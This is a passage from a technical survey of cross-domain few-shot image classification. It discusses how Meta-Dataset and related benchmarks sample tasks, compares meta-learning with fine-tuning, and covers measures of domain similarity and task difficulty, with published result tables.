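| Birds | 30 | 5–30 | 17.5 | 7.4% |
| MSCOCO | 40 | 5–40 | 22.5 | 6.1% |
| Traffic Signs | 43 | 5–43 | 24 | 5.8% |
| Quick Draw | 52 | 5–50 | 27.5 | 5.3% |
| Fungi | 200 | 5–50 | 27.5 | 5.3% |

The number of examples per class also changes. If all the classes are large, a 5-way task averages from 1 to 100 support images per class, depending on β. A 50-way task reaches the limit of 500 support images about nine times out of ten, which leaves 10 per class. A typical Textures task therefore has about six classes with roughly 50 images each, and a typical Quick Draw task has 27 or 28 classes with roughly 20 images each. A model that was equally accurate on drawings and photographs of surfaces in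 tasks of the same size would still score lower on Quick Draw.

Li and colleagues' results show what happens when the tasks change and the model stays the same. These are the scores for URL on four datasets:

| Dataset | Standard sampler | Varying way, 5 shots | 5-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 77.2% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Fungi | 68.1% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.7% |
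| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 57.0% | 61.8% |

URL scores 9 points higher on Textures than on Fungi under the standard sampler, but almost 22 points lower in 5-way 1-shot tasks. It was trained on other classes from both datasets, so neither is a new domain for it, and the reversal comes from the tasks. Moving to 5-way 1-shot removes most of the examples from a Textures task but hardly reduces the number of classes. A Fungi task also loses examples, but it goes from an average of 27.5 classes to five, which makes it easier overall.

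The CIFAR datasets, both unseen in training, also swap ranks. Their images are of the same kind, so the 10-point gap between them under the standard sampler does not reflect a difference in domain shift.

Fixing the way and shot removes this problem when comparing datasets, but the datasets can still differ in how similar their classes are. Comparing two models on the same tasks also controls for class similarity, since both are tested on the same classes with the same number of examples. Even then, the size of the gap between the models depends on the sampler, as the adapter results show.

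### Searching for hard tasks

Two tasks with the same classes, way and shot can still differ in difficulty, because some support images represent their class badly. Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, searched for support sets that make tasks difficult. They note that the best methods average more than 55% accuracy on Meta-Dataset but fall as low as 22% on individual tasks.

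One search for difficult test tasks starts with a set of classes, a fixed query set and a pool of all the other images of those classes. It gives every image in the pool a weight and computes a prototype for each class as a weighted average. It then measures the model's loss on the query images and changes the weights by one gradient step to increase the loss. A second step shrinks most of the weights towards zero, and the k_c images with the largest weights in each class become the support set. An older approach, which swaps support images one at a time, took 20 to 200 minutes per task. The new search is at least 20 times faster, which makes it practical for large datasets.

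Basu and colleagues drew their hard tasks from the same domains as ordinary tasks and used Meta-Dataset's own sampler to set the number of classes and examples. Across a wide range of methods, accuracy was 20–30% lower than on ordinary tasks, and on some datasets, such as Quick Draw, it was as much as 50% lower.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty a user would normally face, because the search uses the labels of the query images to pick the worst support images it can find. It may also favour mislabelled images, since a wrong example raises the loss. But models other than the one that guided the search also failed on the resulting tasks, which suggests that the images themselves are part of the difficulty.

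### The Traffic Signs error

A mistake in drawing tasks can also make them too easy. This happened with Meta-Dataset's Traffic Signs, which consists of 30-frame video sequences, each showing one physical sign. The maintainers described the fault in a GitHub bug report, *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*. Example code in the benchmark's introductory notebook did not set the option that shuffles the images within each class, and shuffling was off by default. Programs based on that code read the images in stored order, so the support and query sets often contained nearly identical pictures of the same sign.

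*Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization* (2021) introduced a method called FLUTE and measured the effect of shuffling on that one model. FLUTE scored 74.8% on Traffic Signs without shuffling and 58.4% with it. Shuffling also lowered its average over the five unseen datasets from 73.2% to 69.9%, so omitting it had made the domain shift look smaller than it was.

The same paper lists unshuffled scores for earlier methods, and the leaderboard that Triantafillou and colleagues keep has shuffled ones.

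| Method | Without shuffling | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CNAPs | 60.2% | 56.5% |
| URT | 69.4% | 51.1% |
| SUR | 70.4% | 53.4% |
| Simple CNAPs | 73.5% | 59.2% |
| FLUTE | 74.8% | 58.4% |

URT was 9 points ahead of CNAPs before the correction and 5 points behind after it. The reruns of earlier methods may have changed other details, so only the FLUTE row isolates the effect of shuffling. Still, the drop varies so much between methods that subtracting a constant from old scores cannot correct them.

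The maintainers changed the conversion program so that it shuffles the Traffic Signs images once, and they corrected the notebook. Data that had already been converted kept the old order, as did code based on the old notebook. Code that used Meta-Dataset's own training loop was never affected. Li and colleagues had used data from the corrected conversion program, and their method's Traffic Signs score rose only from 82.8% to 83.5% when they retested it with shuffling on. Traffic Signs scores from 2020 or earlier need checking before anyone compares them with later ones.

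How a program loads images can matter as much as their order. In a GitHub discussion, the developer of a separate PyTorch reader for Meta-Dataset reported that switching on anti-aliasing, which smooths an image as it shrinks, raised a simple classifier's ImageNet score from 52.7% to 59.7%. PyTorch smooths by default, but TensorFlow, which the original reader uses, does not. A researcher who trains with one library and tests with the other may therefore accidentally introduce a small domain shift.

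## Comparing training sources and methods

Once the test tasks are fixed, researchers can use them to compare models that trained on different data or learned in different ways.

### A plain classifier against meta-learners

Chen and colleagues established cross-domain testing as a separate subject of study. They trained six methods on miniImageNet, all using the same 18-layer network (ResNet-18), and tested them on 600 tasks, each with five bird species and five examples per species. Their Baseline fits a new last layer to the frozen features of an ordinary classifier. Baseline++ does the same but scores each class by the angle between the image's features and the class's weights. Relation Networks, a meta-learning method, trains a small extra network to score how similar a query image is to each class.

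| Method | Type | Accuracy, miniImageNet to birds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary classifier | 65.6% |
| Baseline++ | Ordinary classifier | 62.0% |
| Prototypical Networks | Meta-learning | 62.0% |
| Relation Networks | Meta-learning | 57.7% |
| Matching Networks | Meta-learning | 53.1% |
| MAML | Meta-learning | 51.3% |

The Baseline did much worse against the meta-learners when the training images were also of birds. With a small four-layer network, it scored 64.2% and they scored between 75% and 78%. Deeper networks narrowed this gap. Chen and colleagues also found that earlier versions of the Baseline had been trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). Adding it raised their Baseline's miniImageNet score from 54.5% to 62.5%.

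They attribute the reversal to meta-learners training on support sets from a single dataset, which teaches them to adapt only to tasks of that kind. To test this, they let the meta-learners adapt for longer at test time, training a new classifier on frozen features for Matching Networks and giving MAML 100 update steps instead of its usual few. Both improved a lot, most of all on the birds, so much of their loss came from adapting too little and could be recovered without new source data. Prototypical Networks sometimes got worse from longer adaptation when source and target were close.

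The experiment showed that the ranking of methods changes with the target dataset, but because birds were the only target, it could not show whether the different images or the finer classes caused this.

### ImageNet alone against eight sources

Meta-Dataset's two training options allow a cleaner comparison of sources because both use the same test tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues trained seven methods under each option, and the table shows the results for two of them.

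| Test dataset | Prototypical Networks, ImageNet only | Prototypical Networks, eight sources | Fine-tuning, ImageNet only | Fine-tuning, eight sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.50% | 44.50% | 45.78% | 43.08% |
| Omniglot | 59.98% | 79.56% | 60.85% | 71.11% |
| Aircraft | 53.10% | 71.14% | 68.69% | 72.03% |
| Birds | 68.79% | 67.01% | 57.31% | 59.82% |
| Textures | 66.56% | 65.18% | 69.05% | 69.14% |
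| Quick Draw | 48.96% | 64.88% | 42.60% | 47.05% |
| Fungi | 39.71% | 40.26% | 38.20% | 38.16% |
| VGG Flower | 85.27% | 86.85% | 85.51% | 85.28% |
| Traffic Signs (never in training) | 47.12% | 46.48% | 66.79% | 66.74% |
| MSCOCO (never in training) | 41.00% | 39.87% | 34.86% | 35.17% |

Results improved substantially only on Omniglot, Quick Draw and Aircraft, and they did so for all seven methods. Omniglot and Quick Draw are the two datasets without photographs. Aircraft contains photographs, but ImageNet has very few aircraft classes. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, which may be why training on CUB added nothing for Prototypical Networks on the Birds test.

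Training on more varied data did not consistently improve results on Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, the two datasets outside the training collection. Adding seven training datasets made Prototypical Networks slightly worse on both and hardly changed the fine-tuning baseline. Proto-MAML, the best method overall, gained 3.6 points on Traffic Signs and lost 2.0 on MSCOCO.

Accuracy on ImageNet's test classes fell for every method when other datasets were added to training. The meta-learners' training program picks a dataset at random for each task, so only about one task in eight comes from ImageNet. Some of the drop probably comes from training on fewer ImageNet tasks rather than from any conflict between kinds of image. Triantafillou and colleagues call this random choice naive and leave better ways of mixing sources as an open problem.

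The starting weights matter in a similar way. Triantafillou and colleagues let each meta-learner start from either random weights or the weights of an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's training classes. The ImageNet start usually helped on ImageNet, Birds, Fungi, Flower and MSCOCO. It hurt on Omniglot, Quick Draw and, to their surprise, Aircraft, the same three datasets that gained from the wider training. Two models listed in a table as "trained on all datasets" can therefore differ in how strongly they are biased towards photographs.

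### Keeping the rule, dropping the practice

A meta-learner differs from a plain classifier in that it trains on practice tasks and uses its own rule to build a classifier from the support set. Comparing the two methods does not show which difference matters, so Triantafillou and colleagues added "inference-only" baselines. They trained an ordinary classifier on all the source classes at once, discarded its last layer, and then applied the meta-learner's rule at test time. The inference-only version of Prototypical Networks, for example, uses the prototype rule on features that were not trained on practice tasks.

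"Meta-Dataset" includes versions of Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks and Proto-MAML that are not trained on practice tasks. Relation Networks cannot have such a version because their comparison module has weights that only practice tasks can train.

Training on practice tasks usually gave a small benefit over the inference-only version when ImageNet was the only source. With all eight sources, the benefit often disappeared, and on some datasets the meta-trained version did worse. This is stronger evidence against meta-learning than the result from Chen and colleagues, because the two versions classify in exactly the same way and differ only in their training. When a meta-learner doesn't benefit from a wider collection of sources, part of the reason may be how it trains on several datasets together, so the same data might help a different method more.

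### Distant targets and untrained networks

Guo and colleagues extended the comparison to the four targets of BSCD-FSL. They trained every model on miniImageNet with a ten-layer network and tested it on the same 600 tasks, with five classes and 5, 20 or 50 examples of each. They also included a network with random weights that had never trained on anything, and fitted a linear classifier on top of its features. Scores for 5-way 5-shot tasks were:

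| Target | Random weights | Prototypical Networks | Classifier, frozen features | Classifier, all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 69.7% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| EuroSAT | 58.0% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ISIC | 37.9% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| ChestX | 21.8% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 26.0% |

Fine-tuning beat every meta-learner. Averaged over all targets and shots, fine-tuning all layers reached 67.2% accuracy, while Prototypical Networks, the best meta-learner, reached 59.8%. MetaOpt, a newer method that had led on ordinary few-shot tests, reached 57.4%. Guo and colleagues reported that meta-learning trailed fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average.

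Two of the published averages make meta-learning look worse than it was. MAML ran out of memory on the 50-shot tasks, and its average of 38.8% counts the four missing runs as zero. Over the eight runs it finished, it averages 58.1%, level with Prototypical Networks on the same runs. Matching Networks averaged 50.2%, below the untrained network's 54.0%, and this became one of the study's best-known findings. But at 5 and 20 shots the two are level, at 51.6% each. The deficit comes entirely from the 50-shot tasks, where Matching Networks scored 54.4% on EuroSAT, down from 77.1% at 20 shots despite the extra examples.

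Guo and colleagues also tested the feature-wise transformation of Tseng and colleagues, which varies the scale and offset of features during training to simulate new domains. It lowered the average accuracy of all three methods they paired it with, by 1.9 to 3.7 points. Because the benchmark has only one source dataset, they used the simpler version with preset values. The results are therefore weak evidence about the version that learns those values from several datasets.

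A network with random weights has no source domain to shift from, yet its accuracy also falls down the table, from 69.7% to 21.8%. This weakens Guo and colleagues' interpretation of the fall in accuracy as support for their ordering of the targets. Much of the decline must come from the target tasks themselves. Five crop diseases differ in leaf shape and colour, which even random features capture to some extent, while the findings in ChestX are subtle and all appear on similar grey images.

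Training on miniImageNet improves on a random network by less as the target domain gets further from miniImageNet. With frozen features, the gain is about 18 points on CropDiseases and EuroSAT, 6 on ISIC and 4 on ChestX. This may be because features learned from photographs are less useful for medical images, but it could also be because the medical tasks are so hard with five examples that no features could help much.

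Training on more photograph datasets did little to improve accuracy on the distant targets. Guo and colleagues trained separate models on miniImageNet, CIFAR-100, Textures, CUB and Caltech-256, fine-tuned each one on the support set, and used a selection procedure to choose the most useful layers for each task. Compared with fine-tuning one model, this raised accuracy by 3.5 points on EuroSAT and 1.3 on CropDiseases, but by only 0.7 on ISIC and 0.2 on ChestX.

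### Two benchmarks at once

Fine-tuning and meta-learning had been developed on different benchmarks, so it was possible that each did well only on its own. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* evaluated both on VTAB+MD, which combines VTAB and Meta-Dataset. The Meta-Dataset half has eight test datasets and uses ImageNet only for training. The VTAB half has 18 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. Its images include photographs, satellite images, retina scans, and synthetic scenes in which the model must count objects or estimate distances.

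The leading fine-tuning method was Big Transfer (BiT), which trains an ordinary classifier on a large collection and then adjusts all its weights with a fixed recipe. It was compared with two of the strongest methods on Meta-Dataset, CrossTransformers (CTX) and SUR. CTX compares query and support images region by region and meta-trains on ImageNet alone. SUR trains one feature extractor per source dataset and picks a mixture of them for each task.

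| Method | Training source | Meta-Dataset half | VTAB half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | ImageNet | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Prototypical Networks | Seven sources | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| Proto-MAML | ImageNet | 57.1% | 46.3% |
| Proto-MAML | Seven sources | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline | ImageNet | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline | Seven sources | 63.4% | 55.6% |
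| CTX | ImageNet | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| SUR | Seven sources | 71.0% | 42.9% |
| BiT, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| BiT, large network | ImageNet | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| BiT, large network | JFT, 300 million images | 79.4% | 70.6% |

Training Prototypical Networks on seven datasets instead of one raised their score by 6.5 points on the Meta-Dataset half of the benchmark, where six of the eight test datasets also supply training classes. The same change lowered their score by 1.8 points on the VTAB half, where none do. SUR nearly matched CTX on the Meta-Dataset half but trailed it by 7.5 points on VTAB, despite training on more datasets than CTX.

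BiT had two advantages over the meta-learners on VTAB. The researchers chose its learning rate and number of steps partly on labelled images from the VTAB tasks, but tuned the other methods on Meta-Dataset's validation classes. Tasks with 1,000 examples also favour a method that keeps improving with more data. The older fine-tuning baseline gives a fairer comparison because it got the same kind of tuning as the meta-learners, and it still beat CTX on VTAB by 5.7 points.

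BiT's lead on the Meta-Dataset half comes partly from its larger network and images. With an 18-layer network and smaller images, it fell behind CTX. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) tested the reverse by giving a meta-learner, Simple CNAPs, larger images. Its score on the Meta-Dataset half rose from 68.4% with images 84 pixels wide to 73.9% with larger ones, ahead of both CTX and an 18-layer BiT. On VTAB it reached only 51.4%, against 64.3% for the same BiT. Larger images helped the meta-learner on tasks close to its training tasks but left most of its gap to BiT on other tasks.

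The term "fine-tuning" also covers methods that behave very differently. BiT with 18 layers and Meta-Dataset's own baseline have the same network depth, image size and source, ImageNet. BiT scored 81.7% on Birds against the baseline's 61.2%, but 69.5% on Traffic Signs against the baseline's 85.3%. The two recipes differ in the optimiser, the last layer, feature normalisation and other details. Changing only the baseline's last layer, from one that compares angles to an ordinary linear one, lowered its Traffic Signs score by about 10 points. Gaps of this size between recipes are as large as most gaps that papers attribute to a change of source.

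### Varying training and adaptation separately

The inference-only baselines had separated a method's training from its rule for three meta-learners. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, did this for the field at large. They took 25 trained networks and combined them with eight ways of adapting to a support set, and tested nearly every pair on 5-way 5-shot tasks from Meta-Dataset without ImageNet, 2,000 tasks per dataset. Four of the networks show the pattern:

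| Training method | Source and network | Prototypes | Linear classifier | Adapters | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | miniImageNet, 12 layers | 63.7% | 64.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary classifier | miniImageNet, 12 layers | 67.0% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Prototypical Networks | ImageNet, 50 layers | 68.4% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary classifier | ImageNet, 50 layers | 79.0% | 79.6% | 84.1% | 84.9% |

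For the ordinary classifier with prototypes, a larger source and network added 12 points. Replacing prototypes with fine-tuning added 8 points on miniImageNet and 6 on ImageNet. The ordinary classifier beat Prototypical Networks by 3 points with the small source and by more than 10 with the large one. Luo and colleagues suspect that a classifier learns finer distinctions because it must tell all the source classes apart at once, while a practice task contains only a few.

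They conclude that training and adaptation are uncorrelated, meaning that the best training method is the same whichever adaptation method follows, and vice versa. Their results include exceptions. The Prototypical Network trained on ImageNet scores 0.9 points below IER, a classifier trained on miniImageNet, when both are adapted with prototypes, but 0.9 points above it with fine-tuning. Both differences exceed the stated uncertainty. The conclusion is still a good rule of thumb, and it means that a benchmark can test a new source without trying every method on it.

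The experiment also explains why fine-tuning had looked weak in older Meta-Dataset tables. Triantafillou and colleagues had paired each adaptation method with its own trained network, so their fine-tuning baseline started from different features than the other methods. Later papers copied the baseline's scores but gave their own methods a stronger network. Luo and colleagues cite the task-specific adapters of Li and colleagues as an example. Luo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning needs a much smaller learning rate for the feature extractor than for the new last layer, while most earlier work had used one rate for both. With separate rates and the same starting network as the adapters, fine-tuning beat them for almost every network tested, even though the adapters were designed to prevent the overfitting attributed to fine-tuning.

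Fine-tuning's advantage grew with the size of the support set and was larger on Quick Draw than on ImageNet. The total number of support images mattered, regardless of how they were divided into classes. This partly explains why different methods did best on different benchmarks. A miniImageNet task has 5 or 25 support images. BSCD-FSL tasks have 25, 100 or 250, and the average in Meta-Dataset ranges from 89 for Omniglot to 425 for Quick Draw. Moving from miniImageNet to Meta-Dataset therefore changes the domains and increases the number of support images at the same time, and both changes favour fine-tuning.

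Luo and colleagues then varied the source alone. They trained on random subsets of ImageNet and tested with prototypes. More images per class soon stopped helping, but more classes kept reducing the error along a power law:

error ≈ a · C⁻ᵇ

where C is the number of source classes and a and b are positive constants, so that each doubling of C cuts the average error by the same fraction. On a logarithmic scale the fit is almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.999 for ordinary classifiers.

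Omniglot and ISIC's skin lesions were exceptions, with error first falling and then rising as the ImageNet source grew. Omniglot's tasks are not hard in themselves, since a Prototypical Network trained on other Omniglot characters gets almost everything right. The rising error must therefore come from features that fit ImageNet better and handwriting worse, which makes it one of the clearest signs of domain shift in these comparisons. ISIC has no such in-domain score, so its curve is harder to interpret.

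ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to the best source model. Luo and colleagues compared 36 classifiers with different network designs. On Aircraft, Birds, Textures, Fungi and VGG Flower, few-shot error fell as ImageNet accuracy rose to about the level of the best 2017 networks, then increased as ImageNet accuracy improved further.

### Meta-Dataset scores since 2020

When Triantafillou and colleagues published Meta-Dataset, Proto-MAML was the best method trained on all eight sources and averaged 67.5% on the eight seen datasets. In 2021, Li and colleagues compared a series of later methods.

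| Method | Eight seen datasets | Five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CNAPs | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| SUR | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| URT | 77.4% | 62.9% |
| FLUTE | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| Tri-M | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| URL | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| Adapters | 80.4% | 78.1% |

URT, like SUR, keeps a separate feature extractor for each source. Both did better than Simple CNAPs on the seen datasets but worse on the unseen ones, where none of their extractors fits the data. The adapters build on URL's feature extractor, so their lead over URL on the unseen datasets comes from the adaptation, not from the training source.

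Later progress on this version of the benchmark is harder to follow. Tri-M stores a set of scaling parameters for each source dataset and needs to know during training which dataset a task came from. In *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Topollai and Choromanska (2025) replaced Tri-M's dataset labels with a method that groups similar tasks automatically. Average accuracy over thirteen datasets was 71.4% with or without the labels.

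Topollai and Choromanska's rerun of the original Tri-M scores 2.4 points below the 73.8% that Li and colleagues list for it. On Fungi, the two figures are 48.1% and 58.1%. Many papers claim improvements smaller than these gaps, so a new method needs a baseline rerun under the same conditions. Topollai and Choromanska's score is also well below the 79.5% that the adapters had reached four years earlier, but they aimed to remove an assumption about the training data rather than set a record.

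Other papers from 2025 use the name Meta-Dataset for different tests. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) reports a lead over the adapters and two other methods, but on tasks that always have five classes, with a random number of examples between 1 and 100. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) uses 17 test datasets: the twelve that remain after dropping ImageNet, one of food photographs, and the four from BSCD-FSL. It drops ImageNet to avoid the leak from downloaded weights. Scores from these tests, or from FewTrans in 2026, are not directly comparable with those from 2021. Much of the recent improvement also comes from larger pre-trained models such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose training data does not divide neatly into seen and unseen domains.

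### What the comparisons say about domain shift

Comparing one method across two sources gives the most direct evidence, because the test tasks stay the same and their difficulty affects both scores. The figures from Triantafillou and colleagues show how many points each method gained on three targets when its training included other classes from the same dataset:

| Method | Omniglot | Quick Draw | Aircraft |
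|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 37.5 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
| Matching Networks | 26.0 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| MAML | 28.4 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| Prototypical Networks | 19.6 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Proto-MAML | 19.3 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Nearest neighbour, which gives each query image the label of the most similar support image, cannot adapt its features, and it gained the most of the methods listed on Omniglot. Fine-tuning gained the least on all three datasets. It had less to gain on Aircraft, where it already scored 68.7% after training on ImageNet alone, 15.6 points above Prototypical Networks. A method that learns from the support set can make up for some of what its training source lacked. The accuracy lost on an unfamiliar target therefore depends on the method, and a figure such as "20 points lost to domain shift" is meaningful only when given with the method and the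 number of support images.

The gain comes from more than familiarity with a kind of image. A model trained on other aircraft has also learned to use features such as engines and tail fins, which training on ImageNet does little to encourage. An experiment in the VTAB+MD study shows how much this can matter by comparing a 50-layer BiT trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, with one trained after every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi, about 3% of the data, was removed.

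| Test dataset | Full JFT | Without aircraft, birds and fungi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.1% | 73.1% | −14.0 |
| Birds | 92.5% | 79.2% | −13.3 |
| Fungi | 56.0% | 54.9% | −1.1 |
| Textures | 87.4% | 87.7% | +0.3 |
| Quick Draw | 64.0% | 64.5% | +0.5 |

Results on Omniglot, MSCOCO and Traffic Signs changed by 2.4 points or less, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the losses on Aircraft and Birds. Memorised pictures can't explain them either, because removing only the images that JFT shares with the test datasets changed nothing. The remaining photographs look much like those of birds and aircraft in lighting, perspective and colour. Most of the 13 or 14 points must therefore come from what the model had learned to tell apart, which is task shift by the definition in the first section. The Omniglot and Quick Draw gains could include the same effect, since training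 on other alphabets teaches a model both what ink on paper looks like and which strokes matter.

Even this comparison is impossible for a target that no model in the table has trained on. Prototypical Networks scored about 47% on Traffic Signs and 40% on MSCOCO with either training source, but Meta-Dataset has no training classes from these two datasets. MSCOCO consists of photographs of everyday objects, so a large domain shift from ImageNet seems unlikely. However, its tasks have up to 40 classes and many of its images are small crops from larger scenes, and either could keep scores low even for a model trained on MSCOCO.

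The same problem is more severe on ChestX. Fine-tuning reached 26.0% accuracy with five examples per class and 35.5% with fifty, compared with 20% for guessing. Guo and colleagues didn't compare any models trained on other X-rays, so their results can't show whether 26% reflects poor transfer from photographs or is close to the best accuracy possible with five X-rays per diagnosis.

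## Measuring distance from the source and difficulty of the target

A low score on a target such as ChestX can reflect poor transfer from photographs or a hard task. In *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, Oh, Kim and colleagues quantified both causes. *Domain similarity* compares a target with a particular source, while *few-shot difficulty* describes the target alone. Both measures are less precise than their formulas suggest, but they are good enough to show that BSCD-FSL's ordering of targets by distance also orders them by difficulty.

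### Distance between two sets of class averages

Domain similarity comes from earlier work on fine-tuning. Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, found that networks pre-trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things in 5,089 categories, did much better on bird species than networks pre-trained on ImageNet, but worse on dog breeds. iNaturalist has more images resembling the target birds, and ImageNet has more resembling the target dogs. Cui and colleagues wanted to choose suitable source classes before training, so they needed a way to measure the distance between two collections of images.

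The calculation has four steps:

1. A fixed network, the feature extractor, turns every image in both collections into a list of features.
2. Averaging the features within each class leaves one point per class, like the prototypes of a Prototypical Network.
3. Each point gets a weight equal to its class's share of the images in its own collection.
4. An optimiser finds the cheapest way to move all the source's weight onto the target's points.

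Moving a weight w over a distance d costs w · d. The smallest possible total is the *earth mover's distance*, named after the work of shovelling heaps of earth into holes. If pᵢ are the source averages, qⱼ the target averages and fᵢⱼ the weight that travels from i to j, then

D = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ · ‖pᵢ − qⱼ‖

where the weights leaving each source class add up to its share, and the weights arriving at each target class add up to its share. The similarity is exp(−0.01 · D), which is 1 for identical averages and falls as the distance grows.

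In a small example, the source and target each have two classes, all with weight ½. The source averages lie at (0,0) and (4,0), and the target averages lie at (0,3) and (4,3). The optimal plan moves each source average straight up by 3, so D = 3 and the similarity is e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.970.

If the second target average moves from (4,3) to (0.1,3), the gap between the two target classes shrinks from 4 to 0.1. Five examples will then not be enough to tell the classes apart unless the images within each class lie extremely close together. The second source average is now 4.92 from its new partner, so D becomes (3 + 4.92)/2 = 3.96 and the similarity falls to 0.961. If both target averages then move down to a height of 1, D falls to 2.51 and the similarity rises to 0.975. This is higher than in the first case, although the target classes are still 0.1 apart and just as hard to separate. The formula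 does not use the gaps between target classes, so difficulty needs a separate number.

The formula also gives a larger distance when the source is broader than the target. Suppose the source and target both have classes at (0,0) and (4,0), and the source adds a third class at (40,0). With classes weighted equally on each side, D rises from 0 to 12.7, mainly because a third of the source's weight now has to travel 36 units to the nearest target class. Yet the source still contains both target classes, and Luo and colleagues found that extra source classes usually help. A target with a narrow subject, such as flowers, can therefore be far from ImageNet because most of ImageNet consists of other things.

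*Leveraging Normalization Layer in Adapters With Progressive Learning and Adaptive Distillation* (2023) applies the same distance to Meta-Dataset, with ImageNet as the source. CIFAR-100 and MSCOCO are nearest. VGG Flower, although it consists of colour photographs, is further from ImageNet than the handwritten characters of Omniglot and the digits of MNIST, and only Traffic Signs is further still. However, Triantafillou and colleagues found that adding other classes from the target's own dataset to the training helped Prototypical Networks far more on Omniglot than on VGG Flower, which suggests that Omniglot is further from ImageNet.

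### How much the feature extractor matters

The distance is between features, so it depends on the network that produces them. Cui and colleagues used a 101-layer network trained on JFT, which Google has never released. Oh and colleagues instead used a network of the same depth trained on ImageNet. They then used eight other networks to recompute the similarity between ImageNet and their eight targets.

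Places, a set of scene photographs, was nearest to ImageNet every time, and ChestX was furthest or nearly furthest. The order in between varied more. The main network put CropDisease slightly nearer than ISIC's skin lesions, but all eight others put ISIC nearer. The CUB birds ranked second with the convolutional networks but fifth with two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On another group of datasets, *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found more agreement between networks. The same four datasets were always nearest, and only the order of the furthest three (cars, aircraft and flowers) changed.

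The absolute similarity values mean little. For Places they ranged from 0.478 with one network to 0.969 with another, so similarities cannot be compared between papers that use different extractors. With the main network, all eight targets fell between 0.800 and 0.834, partly because of the constant 0.01 in the exponent. The Meta-Dataset calculation used 0.02, which spreads the values out but leaves their order unchanged. The earth mover's distance, which ran from 18.1 for Places to 22.3 for ChestX, is easier to interpret because it has no arbitrary constant, though it still depends on the extractor.

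These weaknesses matter less for the way Cui and colleagues used the measure. They scored every source class by its similarity to the target and pre-trained on the highest-scoring classes. The selected subsets gave better results than ImageNet on several fine-grained datasets, which suggests that the measure detects useful similarity when the candidates are many classes of ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't show that the measure can rank satellite images against X-rays.

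### Few-shot difficulty

For a number that depends only on the target, Oh and colleagues trained a network on the labels of 20% of the target's images. They tested it on 600 tasks drawn from the remaining 80%, each with five classes and five examples per class, and defined

difficulty = exp(−0.01 · accuracy in percent).

Perfect accuracy gives 0.368 and random guessing gives 0.819. The exponential gives the number the same form as the similarity, but the accuracy alone carries the same information and is easier to read. This accuracy is described as an empirical upper bound on few-shot performance, since the network trains and tests on the same kind of image.

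The ranking of the targets was fairly stable. It was the same for three different random choices of the 20%, with ChestX scoring between 38.2% and 39.6%. With a smaller network, ISIC and CUB swapped places in 1-shot tasks, but the order was otherwise unchanged.

It is less clear what the number means. The 20% is a share of the images, and the same classes appear on both sides of the split, so the network has already learned the classes it is tested on. Using a fifth of the classes instead would have left a single class for training, since ISIC and ChestX have only seven each. For ChestX, the network has seen an average of about 740 labelled X-rays per class before it gets the five support images. This is closer to ordinary classification with a few extra examples than to few-shot learning. A network trained on other chest findings and tested on unfamiliar ones would presumably score below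 39%.

The number also depends on the size of the dataset. A fifth of CropDisease is about 230 images per class, while a fifth of CUB is about 12, too few for a network to learn 200 bird species well. The network trained on that fifth of CUB scored 64.0% on the bird tasks, but one of the same design trained on ImageNet, and never on CUB, scored 83.9%. The supposed upper bound was almost 20 points too low. ImageNet has about 59 bird classes and far more images of each, so training on a large related source helped more than training on a small set of labels from the target. A better estimate of CUB's difficulty would need more bird photographs, or a network trained first on ImageNet and then on CUB.

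### Eight targets, two rankings

The table gives both measures for the eight targets, from nearest to furthest. The last column shows the accuracy of an 18-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, with a new linear classifier for each task. All accuracies are for five classes with five examples each, where guessing gives 20%.

| Target | Similarity to ImageNet | Few-shot difficulty | Accuracy after training on 20% of the target's labels | Accuracy after ImageNet pre-training |
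|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.834 | 0.442 | 81.56% | 79.22% |
| CUB | 0.828 | 0.527 | 64.03% | 83.93% |
| Cars | 0.818 | 0.483 | 72.83% | 66.38% |
| Plantae | 0.816 | 0.476 | 74.24% | 63.21% |
| EuroSAT | 0.805 | 0.380 | 96.74% | 84.73% |
| CropDisease | 0.803 | 0.370 | 99.51% | 92.81% |
| ISIC | 0.801 | 0.574 | 55.55% | 44.10% |
| ChestX | 0.800 | 0.676 | 39.19% | 25.51% |

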